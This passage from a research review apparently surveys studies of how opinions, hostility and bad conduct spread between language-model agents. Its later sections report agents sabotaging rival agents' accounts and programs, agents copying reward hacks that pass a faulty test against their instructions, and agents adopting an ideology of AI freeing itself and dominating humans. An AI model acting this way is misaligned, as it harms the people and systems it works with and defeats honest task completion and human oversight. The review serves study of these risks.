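With 24 results, a 95% interval extends about 2.07 times this amount on either side of the average, from roughly −0.33 to +0.15. This excludes an average polarizing shift as large as those of the French students, who moved 0.28 points on de Gaulle and 0.48 on Americans, but not slight polarization or a somewhat larger move towards neutral.

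The agents mostly compromised. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final mean was between 1 and 2, as were 69% of the individual ratings. The other three groups moved by more than half a point, even though the average shift was near zero. The wording of the agents' profiles also mattered, since one version produced an average shift of −0.44.

Liu and colleagues then tested five possible causes of polarization by adding one sentence to every agent's profile. They compared each version with a matching run that lacked the sentence.

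| Sentence added to the profile | Expected effect on polarization | Change in shift | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.5 |
| The agent would rather not hold the group up | Less | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| It agrees more easily with arguments it hasn't heard before | More | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| It prefers saying what it thinks to settling in the middle | More | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| The question is one of fact, not opinion | More | −0.03 | 2.8 |
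| It cares about the question | More | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Liu and colleagues counted an effect as established if its 90% interval lay entirely on the expected side of zero. Only reluctance to hold up the group met this standard, and it reduced polarization. By a rough calculation, though, a 95% interval for that effect would just include zero, and the sentence about new arguments narrowly missed the 90% standard.

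Agents told to say what they thought took about two and a half times as many turns, but their final ratings were nearly the same. So a long, lively thread doesn't by itself show that its participants are becoming more extreme.

The experiment is less informative about why people polarize. The four agents had only 2.5 speaking turns between them, so some agents in a typical run never spoke. The students in Brauer and colleagues' experiment each stated an opinion up to six times, so these agents had far less opportunity to strengthen their views by stating them. The sentence about new arguments made agents more receptive to such arguments but didn't supply any, and all four agents in a run used the same model. Agents that share a model can quickly run out of things to say. Cau and colleagues told their agents not to reuse arguments, yet fewer than a quarter of the arguments in the divided Mistral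 groups were unique.

The group was also less like-minded than agents who share a complaint, because one member began neutral. The requirement to reach agreement is a weaker explanation for the lack of polarization, since the French students also had to agree and still polarized.

### A minority that never moves

A thread may include an agent whose persona fixes its opinion. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested how far such agents could shift the opinions of others. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2 discussed a policy for ten rounds, and each read everyone's latest opinion and reasons before updating its own. Up to ten of them stayed at +2, the most supportive opinion on a scale from −2 to +2. The others began at −1, 0 or +1 and could move by at most one point per round.

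The table shows how far those others moved on average over 15 runs. The last column is a benchmark in which they start from an average of 0 and each adopts the mean opinion of the other 49 agents in every round.

| Fixed agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
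| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

The other agents moved most of the way to the extreme on every topic when ten agents, a fifth of the group, were fixed. Two fixed agents had a smaller effect, and on climate the others moved less than they did with no fixed agents.

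On three topics, agents became more supportive even when no agent's opinion was fixed. They drifted towards stricter immigration policy about as much as towards climate action, so a general tendency to agree with the statement explains the drift more easily than a political leaning in the model. The fixed agents also always argued for agreement, which makes their influence look larger than it was. Berjawi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a minority fixed at −2, which would show how much harder it is to move agents towards disagreement.

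The paper concludes that language-model agents are more susceptible to a minority than a standard numerical model predicts. In that model, ten agents with fixed opinions moved the others by only 0.47 points. But its simulated members always gave half the weight to their original opinion, whereas the language-model agents saw only their most recent one. Without that weight on the original opinion, plain averaging moves the group about as far in ten rounds as the language-model agents moved. The language-model agents were faster, with most of their movement in the first three rounds. Their final opinions still look like a compromise with members who never changed their minds, and none of them could go beyond what the minority already believed.

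### Borrowed words

Berjawi and colleagues also measured how closely the movable agents' justifications in the last round matched the fixed agents' in meaning. The match was closer when the minority was larger. With four or six fixed agents, it was already substantially closer, even on topics where opinions had moved only moderately.

The differences between topics support the idea that wording can align more than opinion. With large minorities, the justifications matched most closely on AI safety regulation, where opinions moved least, and least closely on climate change, where ten fixed agents moved opinions almost all the way.

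If the same is true of contempt, an agent could repeat a phrase such as "humans are obsolete" and still rate humans near neutral when asked. Anyone who read only the thread would then overestimate how many agents had changed their minds. The next agent also reads only the thread, so the phrase could keep spreading even if no agent's opinion changed. A harsh-sounding thread may therefore show how contemptuous language spreads but be poor evidence of polarization.

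Berjawi and colleagues compared wording only in the last round, so they can't tell whether agents borrowed the minority's language before moving towards its opinion. Like other measures of meaning, theirs also partly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject.

### Agents that arrive divided

Simulations that find deep divisions often build them into the personas. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, based 500 personas on an American election survey and had GPT-4o-mini post, repost and follow as each of them. They measured segregation with the E–I index, the number of ties between parties minus the number within parties, divided by the total. The average was −0.84, meaning 8% of these ties crossed party lines. Of six changes to the platform, favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning was the most effective. It raised the index to −0.74, meaning 13%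 of ties crossed party lines.

These agents formed echo chambers, but Larooij and Törnberg measured whom the agents followed, not whether their opinions changed. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers than moderates (a correlation of only 0.11), which could give extreme posts a larger audience.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, questioned agents with similar personas before they had interacted. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. These judgments, which are close to contempt, didn't soften when the researchers removed each persona's list of people and groups it loved or hated, but they did when the researchers also removed the sentence naming the persona's party.

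When the agents had full personas, almost no ties in the network crossed party lines. After the researchers removed the lists, the party and the past vote from the personas, the share of cross-party ties rose close to the 21.5% found among American legislators on Twitter. Removing the same information only from the public profiles made little difference, so an agent's own instructions mattered more than what it could see about others.

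### Personality without a side

Personas can change the outcome even when they don't assign an opinion. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations, mostly of 100 agents, and varied the agents' personality traits. The agents posted and replied on a simulated platform and privately rated their opinions from −3 to +3. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, on gun control and immigration. Neuroticism is a tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety and anger.

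| Agents' personality | Average distance from neutral | Variance of opinions | Replies between opposing sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate on every trait | 1.30 | 1.26 | 17% |
| Highly agreeable | 1.51 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Highly neurotic | 1.53 | 1.53 | 18% |

Highly agreeable agents held more similar but also more extreme opinions than moderately agreeable ones. They rarely replied to opponents, although there were plenty of them. Highly neurotic agents were just as far from neutral on average, but they split into opposing camps. An agreeable persona may therefore prevent a quarrel and still contribute to a one-sided thread.

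These figures compare different groups of agents, not the same agents before and after discussion, so they don't measure how much discussion changed agents' opinions. The private questions could also have influenced the answers, because they reminded each agent of its previous opinion and of the average opinion in the posts it had seen. When Bin Tareaf removed these reminders, opinions became more extreme overall, but the main effects of personality remained.

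The pattern also varied by topic. In later runs with six topics, highly agreeable agents converged on five but stayed divided on immigration, where personality had the least effect.

### Company and memory

Agents tend most strongly towards agreement in simulations where every agent can hear every other, as in the Ship of Theseus debates. Agents that choose whom they talk to may hear few opposing views. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes simulations of thousands of agents in which those that preferred like-minded partners formed separate clusters. Letting agents follow and unfollow one another could turn small initial differences into lasting divisions.

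In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, letting agents choose whom to pay attention to preserved existing differences but produced none among agents that began without them. Groups that already lean one way may behave differently. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that opinions in simulated groups of similar individuals drifted away from neutral, and adding a language model with neutral instructions drew them back. A few moderate replies might have a similar effect on a thread in which everyone shares a grievance.

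Echo chambers can also vary in strength even when agents' opinions cannot change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a simulation in which 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed whether to regulate advanced AI. Michailidis and colleagues report that changing the number of posts in an agent's feed could strengthen the echo chamber, but changing how much the agent remembered did not.

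Memory may matter more when agents are free to change their opinions. The committed agents that heard from nobody else could still read their own earlier answers, which may have helped keep them on their original side. An agent that sees only its latest opinion, as in Berjawi and colleagues' experiment, has no such record to keep it from shifting. Bu, Chen and colleagues found in *GraphWake* (2026) that arguments planted in agents' memories can also increase polarization.

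None of these experiments had agents discuss their opinions of humans. AI safety regulation does concern the relationship between people and AI, and on that topic Berjawi and colleagues' agents barely changed their opinions unless a fixed minority pushed them. Agents' opinions of humans could change differently, because developers train models to be considerate towards people. In a thread that opens with contempt for humans, this training would work against the tendency to agree with an opening statement, and discussions of ships or vaccines can't show which is stronger.

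## May to November 2026: experiments on how hostility and bad conduct spread between agents

Agents can pick up hostile language without changing their opinions, so experiments on polarization can't settle whether hostility spreads. Yian Wang and colleagues tested this directly in May 2026 with the paired rollouts of *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. (Zongwei Wang, who gave agents Tajfel's reward task, led a different team.)

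In these simulated threads about politics, the agent that replies first has instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. All later agents have the same instructions in both runs, to write as an "engaged user", with nothing that encourages hostility. The researchers then average the toxicity scores of all messages except those by the first replier, and compare the two runs:

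Δμ = μ(hostile run) − μ(constructive run)

For example, if three later replies score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the hostile run and all score 0 in the constructive run, Δμ is 0.3. Δμ excludes the first replier because its insults would otherwise be counted as part of the effect they have on later replies.

The table shows Δμ averaged over 200 seed posts and the average score of the last reply in the hostile runs. In a chain, each message has one reply, to a depth of 4, while in the tree each message has three replies.

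| Layout | What later agents read | Rise in later replies (Δμ) | Last reply, hostile runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The whole thread | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Chain | Only the message they answer | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| Chain | That message and a running summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Chain | Only the running summary | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Tree | The message they answer and a running summary | 0.039 | 0.009 |

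This is clear evidence of contagion, because the paired design rules out differences in subject and the agents couldn't choose which thread to join. In the constructive runs for which the researchers report averages, later replies scored about 0.001, so agents discussing politics stayed civil unless someone was hostile first.

### Did the hostility grow?

On average, hostility faded over the thread. The planted replies in two published examples scored above 0.9. Later replies averaged about 0.27 even when agents could read the whole thread, and the last reply averaged 0.14. If three replies followed the planted one, the first two must have averaged about 0.33.

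The decline was steeper when agents read only the message they were answering, as in the simple reply model. Starting from 0.9, that model would produce the observed average if a were about 0.37, far below the 1 needed for amplification. The replies would then be at 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, but the actual last reply was lower, at 0.017.

Some replies were much more hostile than average. When agents read the whole thread, 5% of later replies scored at least 0.93, about as high as the planted examples. So some agents responded with similar hostility while others stayed calm, and a reader who came across one of the angrier threads could easily conclude that agents make one another more hostile.

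The experiment is also a poor test of whether a mild grievance can grow. If a planted reply scores 0.9, later replies can hardly score higher, because the scale ends at 1. To test for escalation, the researchers would have to plant a mild complaint and see whether the replies became harsher than the complaint.

The effect of hostile replies depended heavily on the thread's layout. In a tree where every agent could read everything written so far, one hostile reply raised the toxicity of other agents' messages by 0.107. In a wider, shallower layout with five replies to each message, it raised toxicity by only 0.025. Moltbook's threads, which seldom got past direct replies to the opening post, look more like the second layout. A hostile agent that kept replying had more than twice the effect of one that replied once, raising toxicity by 0.225 in the tree and 0.060 in the wide layout. A single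 persistent account may therefore do more to make a forum hostile than several agents that each post one hostile reply.

### How a polite summary can prolong a quarrel

Many agents can't reread everything they have seen, so they rely on summaries. In this experiment, the model updated a running summary after every message. It was instructed to keep the summary under 80 words and capture the key points and tone.

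In the hostile runs, the summaries had an average toxicity score of 0.085, and none reached the usual threshold of 0.5. Yian Wang and colleagues illustrate such a summary with the sentence "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". Its wording isn't rude, so a toxicity classifier would not flag it. But language models continue text in keeping with its context, so a model that reads about a heated discussion may write an angry reply. In another example, the summary dropped the insults but kept the division into "us" and "them".

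Adding a summary to the message being answered hardly changed the average rise in toxicity (0.166 without a summary, 0.168 with one), but it made the hostility last longer. The last reply in the chain scored 0.017 without a summary and 0.147 with one. By then, the latest message was often calm, but the summary could still describe a fight. Agents that read only the summary became just slightly more toxic, so polite summaries seem more likely to prolong a quarrel than to start one.

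The researchers tried several ways of cleaning the text. The last column below shows what they call the sub-threshold propagation gap. It is the difference in toxicity between the two runs, counting only replies written after a summary the classifier labeled clean.

| Cleaning method | Rise in later replies | Gap after "clean" summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite any summary that scores above 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.086 |
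| Leave toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Blank out toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Cleaning messages before storing and summarizing them worked best. Summarizing can turn an insult into "strong disagreement", which a filter that looks for insults won't catch. Removing the insult first keeps the conflict out of the summary.

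That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate it from another one. The two most successful methods also hid the insult from the next agent, which would otherwise have read it directly. Leaving toxic messages out of the summary didn't hide them, and it worked less well. The result for rewritten summaries is puzzling. No summary scored above 0.5 in the runs without cleaning, so a rule that rewrites only summaries above that score should have had nothing to rewrite, yet the average rise fell by 86%.

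Most of these results come from gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rise without cleaning was similar, at 0.130, but the gap after "clean" summaries was only 0.015, about a tenth as large. The researchers also trained Llama to prefer replies agents had written in constructive runs. This training, combined with cleaning, reduced the rise to 0.006.

The hostile agent was deliberately made that way, so the experiment can't show how often one would appear on its own. Political posts may also be unusually easy to turn into quarrels. The most important limit for studying contempt is that a toxicity score doesn't identify a target. A later agent might have joined the hostile agent in attacking a politician, or it might have insulted the hostile agent in return. Agents in the invented thread about ignored summaries join in, but retaliation would produce the same scores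 without any shared hostility towards a third party.

### When one writer exaggerates

A thread can also become harsher because one agent writes more aggressively than one would expect from its instructions. In the July 2025 study *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, agents did this after reading sample posts by the people they imitated. Six models replied to posts that 1,186 X users had answered during the 2024 American election, so the researchers could compare each reply with the real user's.

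About 5% of the replies written by people had toxicity scores above 0.6. Google's Gemini and Gemma models exceeded that rate when they had each user's name, biography and 30 of their posts.

The researchers also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts the model had just read. If a reply were like another random post by the same user, it would be more toxic than all 30 about once in 31 times, or 3%. Replies by Google's models showed a sharp peak at the top rank. Replies by most of the other models also ranked above the middle more often than below it. A model could exaggerate a user's tone without producing more replies above the 0.6 threshold than people did, because a reply can be harsher than the user's typical post and still score below 0.6.

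In the reply model, this kind of exaggeration raises b, the writer's own contribution, without any influence from other agents. It could build up if an agent rereads its own posts, as agents on Chirper.ai did, and treats each exaggerated reply as an example of its normal style. The study couldn't test this because each model wrote single replies and never saw them again. Its toxic material was also about American politics, so the study suggests how an agent with a few bitter posts about its owner might develop, but not that an agent with friendly posts would turn bitter.

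### Hostile company and willing apologies

An agent's conversation partners may affect it as much as its own history. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, simulated a forum with 30 agents that played people with different personalities. The program chose which message each agent answered, favoring recent ones, so quarrelsome agents couldn't seek out quarrels. More toxic messages still tended to get more toxic replies (a correlation of 0.39).

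Some of that correlation could come from the topics, which included abortion and other contentious issues. A second test, in which the researchers grouped the five most toxic agents with the least toxic one, gives better evidence. All six became more toxic than they had been in the larger population. But the simulation used an "uncensored" model, one without the usual restraints on offensive language, and the researchers instructed agents to be as toxic as their character required. The test therefore shows only that hostile company can make agents more toxic when they are free to be hostile.

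Arguments between ordinary models often de-escalate instead. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) had pairs of models argue for 16 turns over derogatory words in Bangla. In 3,110 such dialogues, the average escalation score was 1.04 out of 5, and fewer than 1% ended without a resolution. The model cast as the aggressor made the first move towards peace in 87% of dialogues, and the one cast as the victim did so in only 13%.

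In a thread of complaints about humans, the accused person is absent and can't apologize, and every agent present can write as a victim. If agents' willingness to make peace depends on feeling accused, these dialogues may overstate how readily such a thread would become less hostile. One could test this by adding an agent that answers on its owner's behalf.

Hostility may also help agents win arguments. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) simulated debates between pairs of agents and found that toxic agents needed significantly fewer rounds to convince their opponents. An agent might concede just to end an unpleasant exchange, and its agreement would then be poor evidence of what it would write elsewhere.

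### Agents that suspected sabotage

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a conflict that escalated. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first, and only one version of the program could replace the original.

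All the Claude models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. Although nobody had told them to attack anyone, they disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The sabotage became more aggressive as the runs went on.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. More capable models weren't always gentler, since agents running on Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

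Agents made peace when they realized that the others were not hostile but were following conflicting instructions. They removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." This suggests that the belief in deliberate interference kept the conflict going, as Brewer's account of perceived threat would predict. But the agents' goals really were incompatible, as the boys' goals were in Sherif's contests, and that alone may have been enough to start the fight. Researchers could test this by telling some groups about the conflicting instructions from the outset and seeing whether they still fight.

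The conflict offers little support for the idea that agents side with one another against humans. These agents were copies of a single model and still fought, and they turned to humans to settle the dispute. The conflict does show that agents can mistake a bad situation for someone's bad intention. An agent whose owner keeps changing its files might make the same mistake about a person, although Anthropic didn't test that. The agents also escalated through their actions, and an analysis of the toxicity of their messages could have missed almost all of that escalation.

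### How cheating spreads

The strongest evidence that agents copy bad conduct comes from experiments on cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work.

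The table combines results from several of the experiments, all with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

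Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission. In one experiment, agents had no cheat to copy, but telling them in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the number who cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Agents also learned a method from the record, because honest code kept failing and the teammate's code showed a way to pass. That would explain why many agents copied cheats they knew had been rejected.

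In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbors, with no labels. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid assigned the neighbors, so the difference can't be due to agents choosing similar company, as it might be on Chirper.ai. More agents cheated, but individual cheaters didn't get worse. On a forum, the equivalent would be more agents repeating a complaint without the complaint turning into contempt.

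Models again differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. The model hadn't changed, so the habit depended on text the agent could still read. If hostility works the same way, an agent that leaves a bitter thread and starts a new session would probably lose most of its hostility, unless its notes recorded the quarrel.

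Cheating helps an agent finish its task, but insulting humans doesn't. An agent also doesn't need a teammate's example to learn how to insult someone. Of the ways cheating spreads, permission is the most likely to apply to contempt for humans too, since a row of approving replies could suggest that contempt is acceptable in a thread, much as discussion made fines seem acceptable in Smith and Postmes's groups. The cheating experiments make that more plausible, but they had no hostile content and no human target.

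In most of these experiments, the researcher supplied the first cheat, just as the insults were planted in the earlier ones. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates three rates in a population of agents: how often a first lapse occurs without a bad example, how often agents that encounter a lapse adopt it, and how often they correct themselves. Planting an example measures the second rate. Hostility could spread very easily between agents and still be rare if hardly any agent starts it or if agents recover quickly.

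### An ideology that put AI above humans

One set of experiments did spread a message about humans. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. The researchers put six agents to work on a shared programming project and gave one of them an ideology to promote through private messages. In one version, the ideology called for AI systems to free themselves and dominate humans. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its notes at the end clearly advocated the idea.

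Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy in some runs, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never did. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones such as a love of whales. Few converts did anything seriously harmful, but they often discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined. They therefore directed some of their hostility at other agents, even when the ideology was supposed to unite them.

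The result shows that some models will take up an anti-human cause from another agent, but not that they would develop one from ordinary complaints. A complaint such as "My human ignored my summary" doesn't tell the reader to recruit others, whereas the opening instructions in this experiment did. A language model had also repeatedly rewritten those instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

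A second experiment followed ideas through up to ten encounters. In each encounter, an agent exchanged messages with a new one, and both kept only their files afterwards. Many ideas became milder as agents restated them in their own words. In one chain, a message about the superiority of artificial minds turned into a plan to keep things running until humans set some goals. The new agents had OpenClaw's default persona, and its emphasis on being helpful mixed with the ideology. Some versions kept their content much longer, mainly because they included instructions for each agent to copy the text word for word.

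### Slowing the spread

In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions made the agents almost immune to them. An owner could easily add such a warning, but it might not help against ordinary bitterness, which doesn't look like an attempt at recruitment.

Warnings from other agents can work too, if they come early. When the record showed a cheat with no label, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. On a forum, the equivalent might be a reply that disputes a sweeping claim about humans before others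 have agreed with it. However, Vaid tested warnings that named a faulty test and a specific rule, and a dispute about what humans are like has no such rule to cite.

Moderators' messages had less effect in the forum that Fidone and colleagues simulated. They ran each simulation twice, with and without moderation. Generic messages to agents that had written something toxic made little consistent difference. Messages tailored to the agent's personality reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of five simulations and had no effect in the fifth.

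Bans reduced total toxicity much more, mostly by removing messages. The strictest policy banned an agent after its second toxic message and cut total toxicity by roughly half. It also removed 45% of all messages, many of them harmless. By a rough calculation, the remaining messages were only about 13% less toxic on average than those in the unmoderated forum.
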